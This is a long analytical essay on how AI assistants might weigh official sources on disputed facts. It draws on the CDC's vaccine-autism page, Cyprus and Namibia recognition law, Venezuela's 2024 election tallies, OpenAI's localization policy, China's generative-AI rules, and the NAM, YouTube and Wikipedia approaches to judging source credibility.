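Countries recommend different vaccines even when their experts agree on the evidence. By KFF's count, Denmark's schedule covers 10 diseases, while most European countries' schedules cover 15 or more. A vaccine's benefit depends on how common the disease is in a country, and whether it is worth buying depends on its price and what else the money could buy. India, for example, vaccinates babies against tuberculosis at birth, while Britain vaccinates only those at higher risk. Britain added chickenpox to its routine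 schedule in January 2026, about 30 years after the United States.

Which newborns a country should vaccinate against hepatitis B also depends on its health system. Mothers can pass the virus to their babies at birth. If a country tests nearly all pregnant women and reliably follows up the positive results, it can vaccinate only the babies of infected mothers and miss very few. A country with patchier care has a stronger reason to vaccinate every newborn.

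A mother in Copenhagen who asks which vaccines her baby is due should get the Danish list, without a warning that American paediatricians recommend more. Research can show how well the rotavirus vaccine works but not what Danish taxpayers should pay for, so on that part of the question the assistant has to defer to the responsible Danish office rather than to scientific consensus.

This makes the January cut harder to judge than the autism page. A schedule that covers 11 diseases is still longer than Denmark's, so the number alone doesn't rule it out as a competent government's choice. The administration said it aimed to match peer countries, but Denmark is an outlier among them, and a schedule that suits its disease rates and follow-up may not suit the United States. An assistant can fairly describe the cut as a disputed policy and give the AAP's objections. It shouldn't call the shorter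 schedule false, because a schedule is a recommendation, though the factual claims that support it can be true or false.

Other parts of the programme do rest on a factual claim. The August order calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, and Trump told reporters that the combined shot can be "quite lethal" and that separate shots are safer. KFF found no evidence for this. Neither Canada, Australia nor any European country recommends separate shots over the combined one. Outbreaks increased in Japan after it moved away from the combined vaccine in the 1990s. Whether separate shots are safer doesn't depend on a country's costs or disease burden.

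Regulators can also disagree about a drug when no local conditions explain the difference. On 22 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began changing the label of paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) to mention a possible association between its use in pregnancy and autism. That day, President Trump told pregnant women not to take it. The European Medicines Agency said on 23 September that no new evidence called for a change in its advice, which was that pregnant women could take paracetamol when they needed it, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time.

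The two agencies were closer than the headlines suggested. In a letter to doctors, the FDA's commissioner conceded that nobody had established a causal relationship. The agencies disagreed about how much warning a weak association deserves. The best evidence supports the European position. Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability*, used records of about 2.5 million Swedish children. They found slightly more autism among children whose mothers had taken the drug. The difference vanished when they compared siblings of whom only one had been exposed, which suggests that something else about those families explained it. An assistant that followed this research would give the same account of the risk in Boston and Brussels, and could add that the American label carries a warning. If a user asked for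 the American position, the FDA's letter would be a much better source than the president's remarks.

### Interests and mistakes

Critics of the consensus view reply that professional societies are not neutral either. Paediatricians earn part of their income from giving vaccines, and Kennedy has attacked the AAP for taking donations from vaccine manufacturers. The AAP has also sued him, which makes it a party to the dispute on which an assistant might cite it. These are fair reasons to check its statements, and such checks are the main test under the view that a body must earn deference by its independence.

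They are weaker reasons to doubt the finding on autism. Much of the evidence came from Denmark's health registers, which American paediatricians don't run. Bodies with different outlooks also criticised the August order. The Association of Health Care Journalists lists the American Lung Association and the Christian Medical and Dental Associations among the critics, along with the societies whose members give the vaccines. A society's interests matter more when it goes beyond the research, for instance on whether a vaccine is worth its price or how often a child should see a doctor. An assistant should give the society less weight on those points.

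The more serious objection is that experts have been wrong, as the AAP was about peanuts. In 2000 it advised parents to keep peanuts from infants at high risk of allergy until age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit et al., 2015) then found that avoidance did harm. Among infants who showed no sensitivity to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided it were allergic by age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it regularly. An assistant that followed the AAP's advice in 2001 would have helped to cause the allergies that parents were trying to prevent.

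In 2001, before the trial, the assistant would have had no obvious alternative, but it could have told parents that the advice rested on little more than expert opinion. The claim that MMR doesn't cause autism rests on studies of hundreds of thousands of children, so it is much less likely to be reversed. The assistant should therefore pass on how strong the support is, as well as who endorses the conclusion. This also helps when the societies disagree among themselves, as American ones do about the age at which women should start having mammograms. The assistant then has to tell the user that there is no professional consensus to follow.

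### Giving the evidence and the rule separately

Even with the best evidence, a parent may need to know whether the school will admit her child and whether the insurer will pay, and the AAP decides neither. States set the requirements for school entry, and all but California, Connecticut, Maine and New York allow religious exemptions, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026). All states allow medical exemptions. Totenberg and Hopz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* that on 3 December 2026 the US Supreme Court turned down a Maine father who wanted his son exempted from the state's requirements.

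Federal recommendations matter more for insurance, because US law ties much of vaccine coverage to them, but the changes so far have had little effect on what families pay. Private insurers have pledged to keep covering the existing childhood vaccines until the end of 2027. KFF doesn't expect the new categories to change coverage under Vaccines for Children, the federal programme for children whose families might not be able to afford vaccines.

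An assistant can answer questions about evidence separately from questions about rules. Suppose a mother in Maine has read on the CDC's site that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, and asks whether she has to give it to her son. The assistant can tell her that large studies have found no link, and that the CDC changed its page in November 2025 over the objections of the main medical societies. It can then explain that Maine requires the vaccine for school and allows medical but not religious exemptions, and that the state's health department or the school can confirm what she has to submit. If she moved to a state with a religious exemption, only the answer about the rule would change.

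The two parts also go out of date at different speeds. Trump's August order directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that the administration considers in conflict with parental authority, so the answer about Maine needs a date. The answer about autism will probably hold until someone publishes a better study than the Danish ones. Keeping the two parts separate also avoids the false balance of treating the CDC's page and the research as equal opinions.

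Nobody seems to have published a test of how assistants answered questions about vaccines and autism after the CDC changed its page. *Whose Facts Win?* found a preference for government sources, which is a concern because a web search can now return the revised text under a CDC address. But models have also learned from decades of papers and official statements that reject the link. Which influence is stronger may depend on the model and on whether it searches before it answers.

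## The view that the government in control should say what is official

Two governments claim northern Cyprus, and supporters of this view want an assistant to determine which one governs there and treat its offices as official. The Republic of Cyprus has the better legal claim to the coastal town of Kyrenia, but its officials have not run the town since 1974. The people who live there register their cars, pay their taxes and vote under the other administration.

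The practical case for the view is that people live under the rules of whoever can enforce them. A shopkeeper in Kyrenia who pays tax to a government that doesn't control the city may lose the shop, even though the United Nations recognizes that government. Users also need to know about unjust rules at least as much as just ones. Someone deciding whether to join a protest wants to know what the police will treat as a crime, and an assistant that leaves this out because the government is illegitimate puts its user in danger.

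Supporters also argue that technology companies have no mandate to choose between rival governments. If a company in San Francisco decides which of two governments in Cyprus deserves obedience, it makes foreign policy for people who did not elect it and cannot vote it out. Supporters would rather the company defer to whichever government controls a town, because control is a question of fact that the company can answer without judging anyone's right to rule.

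States also claim a right to regulate services on their territory, and they already regulate banks, pharmacies and broadcasters. Both democracies and autocracies claim this right. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, and few people think an American company should be exempt there.

### Recognition and effective control

International lawyers have long dealt with disputed governments, and they distinguish recognition from effective control. Recognition is one state's acceptance of another state or government. Each state decides for itself whether to grant it, often for political reasons. A government has effective control when it actually runs a territory through working courts, police and offices.

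The classic case is the Tinoco arbitration of 1923. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later. Britain had never recognised his government, but later pressed claims for British companies that had done business with it. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's had been the real government because it controlled the country. He treated other states' refusal to recognise it as only weak evidence against this, because they had based their refusal on how Tinoco took power rather than on whether he controlled the country.

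Recognition would be an awkward standard for an assistant, since somebody would have to choose whose recognition counts. In January 2019, Venezuela's opposition-led National Assembly refused to accept Nicolás Maduro's new term and swore in Juan Guaidó, the assembly's president, as interim president of the country (The Carter Center, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, 2025). The United States and dozens of other countries recognised Guaidó, while Maduro kept control of the ministries and the army. An assistant that followed Washington would have named a president who had no control over the passport office in Caracas. It would also have seemed to serve American policy. That suspicion is hard for OpenAI to avoid, because it offers its partnerships with foreign governments "in coordination with the US government" (OpenAI, 2025).

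But recognition mattered outside Venezuela. In 2019 Guaidó's assembly decreed that expired Venezuelan passports would stay valid for another five years, and the United States accepted them. A Venezuelan in Miami therefore needed to know about a decree from a body that controlled almost nothing in Venezuela. The government in control decides what its own offices do, but the country that receives a document decides whether to accept it.

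### The Namibia exception

South Africa governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate, which the UN General Assembly ended in 1966. South Africa stayed anyway. The Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked what legal consequences this had for other states. The International Court of Justice (1971) advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to leave and, by 11 to 4, that UN members must not treat its rule as legal. They were not to make treaties with South Africa when it claimed to act for Namibia, send consuls to Namibia, or have economic dealings that might entrench the occupation.

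The judges did, however, take control into account. South Africa remained liable to other states for what it did in Namibia, because liability rests on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". They also made an exception for official acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, whose effects "can be ignored only to the detriment of the inhabitants". The Namibian people were the injured party, and a foreign ministry that rejected their marriage certificates would have harmed them further.

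The opinion is about the duties of states and doesn't bind companies, but its reasoning also suits an assistant. Suppose a couple whose daughter was born in Kyrenia ask how to get her birth certificate. The assistant should send them to the northern registry, because that office recorded the birth. It should also ask where they plan to use the certificate, since an office abroad may want further proof. It doesn't have to call the northern administration a state. The Court told governments that still had consular relations with South Africa to make clear that these relations didn't imply recognition of its authority over Namibia. An assistant can likewise add a sentence saying that sending the couple to the registry doesn't imply recognition of the northern administration.

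The exception has limits, and a buyer of land in Kyrenia could lose a lot of money by missing them. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights quoted the passage about births and marriages but refused to accept that the northern administration had validly taken a Greek Cypriot woman's land. A British couple, the Orams, later built a villa on land that a displaced Greek Cypriot still owned under the Republic's law. A court in the Republic ordered them to demolish it, and in 2009 the EU's top court held that other member states had to enforce such judgments. An assistant that told the Orams only that the northern land registry was "official" would have steered them into that lawsuit. Knowing who controls a territory helps an assistant identify who issues documents there, but is much less useful for predicting whether a court elsewhere will honour them.

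### Venezuela's 2024 election

Control is an even worse guide to how people voted. Venezuelans voted for president on 28 July 2024, on electronic machines that printed a tally sheet at each of 30,026 polling stations. The National Electoral Council was the authority responsible for the election. Shortly after midnight its head announced that Maduro had beaten the opposition's Edmundo González by 51.2% to 44.2%, with 80% of results in. On 2 August the council raised Maduro's share to 51.95% and cut González's to 43.18%.

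According to the UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024), the council made both announcements orally and published no results to support them. It blamed a cyberattack, then cancelled three audits, including one that could have shown whether an attack took place. The panel knew of no other contemporary democratic election in which officials had announced an outcome without publishing the details or giving candidates the tabulated results.

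The first announcement has problems that anyone can check. The council called Maduro's lead of 704,114 votes irreversible, yet by its own later total about 2.3 million votes were still uncounted. The Carter Center, an American non-profit that observes elections, also notes that statistical anomalies in the percentages circulated widely. The council's figures for Maduro, González and the other candidates add up to 10,058,774 votes. To the nearest vote, Maduro's 5,150,092 is 51.2% of that total and González's 4,445,978 is 44.2%. A tenth of a percent of the total is about 10,000 votes, so the chance that a real count would match a percentage with one decimal place this exactly is roughly one in 10,000, and the chance that both would is about one in 100 million. An innocent explanation is that somebody calculated the votes from rounded percentages, but the council's president would still have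 read out vote totals that nobody had counted.

Meanwhile the opposition's agents had collected tally sheets from 81.7% of the polling stations and posted them online. The sheets showed 7,156,462 votes for González and 3,241,461 for Maduro, or 67.1% to 30.4%. The missing stations had 3,576,544 registered voters. If all of them had voted for Maduro, he would still have lost by more than 300,000 votes. The Carter Center therefore called the announced result statistically impossible.

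That argument works only if the sheets are genuine. The Carter Center examined several paper originals and found that they were printed on the council's security paper and carried the signatures of polling staff and party agents, as well as the machines' digital signatures. It also compared the opposition's typed-up figures with the photographed sheets for 100 randomly chosen stations and found no discrepancies. The UN Panel of Experts examined a small sample of the sheets and found every security feature in place, though it did not review the vote totals and had no mandate to judge who won. Both teams were in the country at the council's invitation.

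The government replied that the sheets were forgeries but offered no evidence. Its foreign minister, Yván Gil, accused the UN panel of spreading "a series of lies", according to VOA's *Venezuela attacks UN with 'propaganda' accusation for reporting election transparency issues*. VOA is an American government broadcaster and unsympathetic to Maduro, but Gil's reply is weak regardless of who reported it, because the council and the ruling party could have published their own copies of the sheets. In EEAS's *Venezuela* (2024), the EU's foreign policy chief also criticised the announced results as unsubstantiated, but that statement adds little evidence because it relied on the panel's report.

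Venezuela's Supreme Court upheld the result on 22 August after a review that excluded the opposition. The court never published the review's method. An assistant that ranks courts above agencies would therefore have given the same wrong answer about the votes as one that followed the government in control.

### Who holds office and who got more votes

Maduro governed for another year and a half, until American forces captured him in January 2026 and took him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. On 29 October she promised new elections under a reformed electoral authority, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026). She set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) reports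 that in November she told *The New Yorker* she didn't know whether she would run.

An assistant now needs three names to answer questions about the Venezuelan presidency. The council declared Maduro the winner in 2024. The tally sheets show that González got more votes, but he has never held the office, which Rodríguez now holds. A user who asks "Who is the president of Venezuela?" wants to know who holds the office, and an assistant can't learn that from the council's certificate or the tally sheets.

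Ordinary news reports are enough for that question, partly because outlets with opposed sympathies agree on the answer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes Maduro as "forcibly seized" and reports his claim to immunity as a head of state, yet it calls Rodríguez the acting president. Agreement among governments is much weaker evidence about the vote count, since few of them had examined the sheets. The evidence for the count is the sheets themselves and the work of people who checked them.

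The view about control works well for the first question. An assistant following it would have named Maduro in 2025 and Rodríguez in 2026, without having to decide whether either deserved the job. But even in this case, control is a matter of degree. Rodríguez runs the ministries, but CNN Chile's *Elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) describes her promise of elections as coming amid a roadmap driven by Washington. If the United States strongly influences when Venezuelans vote, an assistant that relies only on the government in Caracas for the likely timing may miss the better source.

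At the next election, voters will have to follow the electoral authority's deadlines, whoever runs it. La Verdad's *Oenegés instan a renovar el CNE antes de diciembre* (2026) reports that fourteen non-governmental organisations asked in August for a new council before December, because officials close to the ruling movement still controlled the old one. The deadlines could be hard to find. The council's website went offline the day after the 2024 vote, and the council practically disappeared from public view online until it resurfaced on social media in June, according to Correo del Caroní's *CNE reaparece en redes para anunciar “capacitación” para la nueva consulta popular* (2026). If the council has no page to link to, an assistant may have to rely on newspapers for its announcements and tell the user so.

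### OpenAI's localization policy

Governments in control increasingly want to influence the assistant itself. Adapting an assistant to a country's language, law or norms is called localization. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains what the company will and won't adapt. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, localization may affect language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT is supposed to disclose in each affected response what type of information was left out and why. It must identify anything added in the same way.

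Under this policy, ChatGPT could use local Spanish and examples when answering a Venezuelan, but it could not leave the tally sheets out of an account of the 2024 election to please the government. If a law banned publishing them, ChatGPT would have to tell the user that it had left out information about the results because of that law.

Leaving out a fact changes the balance of facts, which weakens the promise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, is more open about this limit. It bars localization from overriding its binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". Together, the two documents commit OpenAI to balance as far as local law permits, and to a notice where the law prevents it.

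The promise also covers only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages outside developers and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. The company's first localization pilot, for students in Estonia, may fall outside the promise because it is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT, but explains that objectivity is a default that developers and users can override with explicit instructions. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model is a developer, so it could override that default.

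OpenAI won't allow anyone, including a government ministry, to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. A government chatbot that gave opposition voters the wrong polling date would clearly break these rules, but it is much less clear whether one that always praised the government would.

### The Emirati version and China's rules

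The United Arab Emirates may test that boundary. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the local dialect and possibly to local speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. That claim comes from a single anonymous source and describes only the UAE's hopes, and the details were still unsettled, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

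People in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits an answer. The plan is formally consistent with OpenAI's policy, because the policy's strictest promises cover this public version and any political line would appear in the government version. How much this matters depends on who uses the government version. Civil servants drafting memos can presumably recognise their employer's opinions. But in 2025 OpenAI advertised "customized ChatGPT to citizens" as part of its country partnerships, for uses such as healthcare and education. A citizen who asks a health ministry's chatbot about an outbreak has less reason to suspect a political line.

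China regulates AI assistants much more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which several ministries issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public within China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. It also requires them to make generated content more accurate and reliable. A provider can meet both the political and the accuracy requirements on most subjects, but it can hardly do so on the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

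The Measures apply only within China's territory, which fits the argument that a state may shape services where it governs. But people elsewhere download Chinese models, which can retain behavior that developers trained into them to satisfy Chinese regulators. A user in Nairobi may then get answers shaped by the rules of a government that has no control over Kenya. The third view does not justify this, and its supporters ought to object to it.

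### What local law can ask of an assistant

Most content laws require an assistant to stay silent about something, and a developer can usually comply without making its model say anything false. Even if a law requires the official position to appear, the assistant can attribute it to its source. Under almost any law, an assistant in Caracas could have told anyone who asked that the National Electoral Council declared Maduro the winner, which was true on election night and is still true. It could have done so without ever saying that Maduro received more votes, which was false when the council announced it.

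A model can't always refuse to answer, though. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on how providers should test their models. It calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should not refuse, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. The second set covers subjects including China's political system and history, and the content rules apply to those answers too. If a provider's model can't refuse a question or answer it freely, it can only attribute the official position to its source. If regulators won't accept that, the honest course is for the provider to leave the market. A foreign company may have no mandate to choose people's authorities, but that doesn't oblige it to assert what it knows to be false on a government's behalf.

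Disclosure is better than silent censorship because users who see a notice know that something was withheld, and many can look for it elsewhere. Journalists can also collect the notices and compare them across countries. But a government that can censor facts can also prohibit these notices, and OpenAI's policy has no provision for that.

A notice that information is missing also can't fix an answer that misleads without it. Suppose Venezuelan law forbade any mention of the tally sheets, and ChatGPT replied that the council had declared Maduro the winner with 51.95%, then added that some information had been omitted. Every word would be true, but many readers would still conclude that Maduro got more votes. It would be better to withhold the percentages too and tell the user that the law prevents a full answer about how people voted. The assistant could still say who holds office, because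 that doesn't depend on the missing evidence.

Omissions do more harm when they concern health and safety. If a government banned reports of a cholera outbreak, a parent who read that ChatGPT had left out "information about public health" would not know to boil the water. OpenAI promises consumers easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and also promises to respect local law, but its policy doesn't specify which promise takes priority. The argument from mandate is weakest here, since the parent has not authorised anyone to keep the outbreak secret. If the developer can't lawfully warn users, it should at least make sure the assistant never tells them the water is safe.

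## The view that a body must earn deference by its independence and openness

Supporters of the fourth view want an assistant to defer on questions of fact only to bodies that are independent of anyone with a stake in the answer and that let outsiders check their work. They conclude that neither legal authority nor professional expertise is enough from cases such as these: Venezuela's electoral council was legally in charge in 2024 when it announced a result that the tally sheets contradicted, and the American Academy of Pediatrics had expert members when it gave harmful advice about peanuts.

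The best argument for this view is that people can judge a body's independence and openness without understanding its subject. Nobody needs to know epidemiology to find out whether a minister can dismiss the head of a health agency, or statistics to notice that an election commission has announced percentages but no results by polling station. A lack of either quality is often visible before a body fails, when a warning is still useful. A body that has lost trust can also win it back by publishing its data and correcting its mistakes.

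### Judging experts from outside

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each gives, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. A novice can often check an expert's past answers because many answers become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, only the commission has the full count on election night, but anyone can add up the polling stations' sheets once they are public.

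Agreement is often worth less than it seems. Goldman measures the weight of an expert's statement by a ratio: the probability that the expert would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. When a second expert agrees with the first, the novice multiplies this by another ratio:

P(second agrees | first asserts it, and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first asserts it, and it is false)

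A health ministry that copies every page the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes will agree with the WHO whether the WHO is right or wrong, so its agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a ministry that copies 80% of the pages without checking any of them. But if a ministry reads the studies itself, and would agree 90% of the time when the WHO was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, its agreement triples the odds that the WHO's statement is true, because 90% is three times 30%.

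In discussing interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies.

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) offers criteria that someone with a high-school education and a web browser could apply. Laypeople judge the expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility" of whoever is making a claim. Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. Reasons to doubt someone's honesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picking data and misrepresenting opponents. Epistemic responsibility means being answerable to other researchers, and people lose it by withholding data or taking their claims to the press before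 experts have seen them. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the great majority of trustworthy experts agree, and then to accept their conclusion.

People are also epistemically irresponsible when they repeat a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Anderson's example is a denier of evolution who says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists the fossil ancestors of the whale, and the denier repeats that there are none. An onlooker who has never heard of these fossils can still see that the denier hasn't answered.

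Goldman and Anderson wrote mainly about individual experts, and some of their criteria fit institutions badly. Anderson's ranking of expertise fits worst, since agencies don't hold doctorates and the scientists behind an agency's reputation can resign. The track record criterion fits as long as the people and procedures that earned the record are still there. The criterion about interests fits well, because the public can usually find out who appoints and dismisses an agency's head. The criteria about sharing data and answering critics fit best, because the public can see whether an institution does both.

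Anderson's tests need to be applied with some care. Her test for responding to critics concerns only the form of a reply. Venezuela's government would pass it, because it replied to the opposition's tally sheets by calling them forgeries, which is the right kind of answer. The electoral council still fails her test for sharing data.

### The National Academy of Medicine's principles

In 2021 the National Academy of Medicine (NAM), a US body that advises on health policy, convened experts to help social media companies identify good sources. YouTube gave $100,000 towards the costs, but the experts were unpaid. *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* set out their three principles. A source should be science-based, in line with the best evidence available at the time. It should be objective, taking steps to limit conflicts of interest. It should also be transparent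 and accountable, disclosing its conflicts, its errors and the limits of what it knows.

The group thought it infeasible to start by judging thousands of bodies individually, so it looked for categories of source that others already check. Accreditors inspect hospitals and universities, and the National Library of Medicine vets the journals it indexes. For government bodies, the group relied on laws that expose them to scrutiny. Congress can demand documents and sworn testimony from the CDC, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and advisory committees must work in the open. The group concluded that platforms could generally treat government organisations as credible.

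The paper raised doubts even then, noting that the CDC had withdrawn three pieces of COVID-19 guidance for failing the agency's own scientific standards, after allegations of political pressure on staff. It added that an agency's openness depends on the leaders in office. It therefore recommended that platforms check what sources publish as well as who they are, and visibly withdraw the signal of credibility from any source that stopped meeting the principles.

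Many members of the public had asked for a simple rating, but the group refused to set a numerical threshold because the attributes of a good source don't all matter equally. It also advised against the labels "credible" and "non-credible", preferring a factual description, such as "Accredited Health Care Organization", so that users could judge for themselves.

All of this concerned American organisations. HIFA's *Three publications on the credibility of health information on social media* (2022) reports that in December 2021 the WHO asked fifteen experts whether the principles would work elsewhere. They agreed that the principles apply broadly. But according to the National Academy of Medicine's *NAM & WHO Encourage Digital Platforms to Apply Global Principles*, they warned that culture, language and a country's politics affect which sources people find credible.

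### How YouTube applied them

YouTube used the principles to decide which channels get a label under their health videos and a place on a special shelf in search results. In an earlier help page, YouTube gave "government accountability rules" as the check that qualifies government bodies. In Britain, National Health Service organisations certified themselves against the service's own standard, while French doctors and nurses had to be on a national register.

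On its page for applicants, YouTube exempts government organisations in eleven countries, including India, Mexico and South Korea, from applying. Organisations elsewhere can send a request through a feedback tool, and approved channels may take months to appear.

This applies the NAM group's conclusion about governments without the reasoning behind it. The group trusted American agencies because Congress and the public can force them to disclose information. In November 2025 YouTube brought its health panels to the United Arab Emirates, where its head of health said the same standards apply (Arab News' *YouTube launches Health Panels in UAE to boost access* (2025)). But the UAE's Federal National Council is an advisory body without Congress's power over ministries. If an Emirati ministry qualifies just by being a government body, viewers can't judge its independence from its label.

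The exemption also makes it hard for a government body to lose its label. YouTube periodically reassesses accepted applicants, but its page mentions no such review for bodies that never had to apply. The published process includes no step that would have put the CDC's label at risk when the agency rewrote its page on autism.

YouTube has since become less open about its method, which is a step backwards by the NAM group's third principle. Its newer help page, *Get health information on YouTube*, mentions only "principles developed by experts" and omits the NAM and the list of checks.

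YouTube has also changed its rules for removing videos. An earlier version of its *Medical misinformation policy* banned misinformation that contradicted either local health authorities or the WHO. The newer version names only local authorities, so it has no outside check when a country's own agency is wrong. It still lists the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as an example of banned content. But the local authority in the United States now maintains that studies haven't ruled out a link, so a moderator there could find that the rule and the example conflict.

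The National Academy of Medicine has begun to judge answers as well as sources. Its *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI* describes a panel, funded by Google with $140,000, that set out to rate answers to 100 common nutrition questions. Some answers came from people and some from a model based on Google's Gemini, and the panellists weren't told which. The raters don't have to presume that any source is credible, but every answer needs at least two experts, so this method can cover only a sample of what an assistant writes. Two panellists reported ties to food industry groups, including the National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the Almond Board of California.

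### Wikipedia's public verdicts

Wikipedia's editors judge sources individually, in discussions that anyone can read. Their list *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* records the verdicts on sources that have come up repeatedly, and absence from it doesn't count against a source. An editor with new evidence or a new argument can reopen a verdict.

According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine in 2019, which is close to banning it, in a single decision about many sources associated with Russian disinformation. The following year, somebody pointed out that nobody had discussed 112 Ukraine specifically. Editors then reviewed the channel and changed its rating to "generally unreliable", a milder verdict.

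The episode reflects well on the method because the record of the discussion let someone find the mistake, but it also shows a weakness, since the mistake lasted about a year. The judges are volunteers and may share an outlook. An AI developer could publish its reasons and give people the right to reopen a case without leaving the decision to whoever volunteers.

### Scoring an electoral council and a health agency

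The table applies the criteria to Venezuela's National Electoral Council on the 2024 vote count and to the CDC on vaccines and autism. A score of 2 means the feature is a good reason to trust the body on that subject, 1 means the evidence is mixed, and 0 means the feature is a reason for doubt.

| | Electoral council | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | 2 on paper, 0 in practice | 1 on paper, 0 in practice |
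| Published data and reasons | 0 | 1 |
| Correction record | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement with peer bodies abroad | 0 | 0 |

On paper, Venezuela's electoral council is more independent than the CDC. The constitution excludes people with ties to political organisations from the council and gives its members seven-year terms. The National Assembly appoints them by a two-thirds vote and can remove them only after a Supreme Court ruling. But the council's president in 2024, Elvis Amoroso, had previously been the comptroller who barred Juan Guaidó from public office. The Senate must confirm the CDC's director, but the president can dismiss the director at any time. In August 2025 the White House dismissed Susan Monarez within weeks of her confirmation. She testified that she had refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. Kennedy disputes her account.

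US presidents could dismiss the CDC's director at will even during the decades when the agency's vaccine advice matched the research. Written rules on appointments are therefore a rather weak guide to whether an agency's advice is reliable. An assessor learns more from who gets the job and what happens to people who disagree with the government.

The council gets a 0 for data because it published no detailed results. The CDC gets a 1 because its page gives reasons and cites studies that readers can look up. It doesn't get a 2 because, according to Demetre Daskalakis, a senior official who resigned in August 2025, the agency's scientists took no part in writing the page and the data are "unvetted" (NPR, *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism*, 2025).

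The council had a poor record of correcting its errors well before 2024. In 2017 Smartmatic, the company that supplied its voting machines, said that the council had overstated turnout by at least a million votes. The council rejected the claim, and in 2024 it cancelled the audits that might have settled a similar dispute. The CDC withdrew the faulty COVID-19 guidance but has left its autism page in place despite the medical societies' replies.

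Agreement with peers means something different for each body. Other countries' electoral commissions have never seen Venezuela's ballots, so their opinion would be worth little. The nearest equivalents are the Carter Center and the UN panel, and both criticised the council. For the CDC, a WHO committee on vaccine safety reaffirmed in December 2025 that the evidence shows no link between vaccines and autism. But health agencies read one another, so Goldman's warning about copied opinions applies here. The NAM group noted that both the WHO and the CDC were slow to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. The Danish studies are therefore better evidence against the CDC's page than the WHO's disagreement.

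The scores are useful as a guide to how much an assistant should check a body's claims before repeating them, but adding them up would be a mistake. The CDC earns a point for citing its studies, even though those studies contain no good evidence that vaccines cause autism. Its openness makes the error easier to catch but shouldn't make the claim more believable.

Each score also applies to only one subject. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that doctors and public health advocates said people could no longer trust the CDC. A low score for one page can't establish that the whole agency is untrustworthy. The CDC's measles counts, for example, come from state and local health departments, which would notice if the agency changed them.

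### Objections to scoring public bodies

Critics object that whoever keeps the scores gains political power. A company that marks down a health agency influences what millions of people believe about their government, and governments can pressure the company. Tubefilter's *YouTube is fine with creators spreading misinformation, actually* reports that Alphabet, YouTube's parent, complained in a letter to Congress that the Biden administration had tried to dictate its moderation. YouTube also opened a way back for accounts it had permanently banned over falsehoods about COVID-19 or elections. Scores kept by such a company might change with the party in power.

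Supporters reply that someone has to assess sources under any rule of deference. YouTube, for example, judges all government bodies at once when it presumes that they are credible. The NAM group suggested having an independent third party that no platform funds alone do the checking, and a developer could publish the evidence for each score, as Wikipedia's editors do. Limiting the scores to questions of fact would also reduce the assessor's power, because no score could lead an assistant to tell voters to ignore a deadline. The assessor would still have some power, and a developer would have to defend each score on its evidence.

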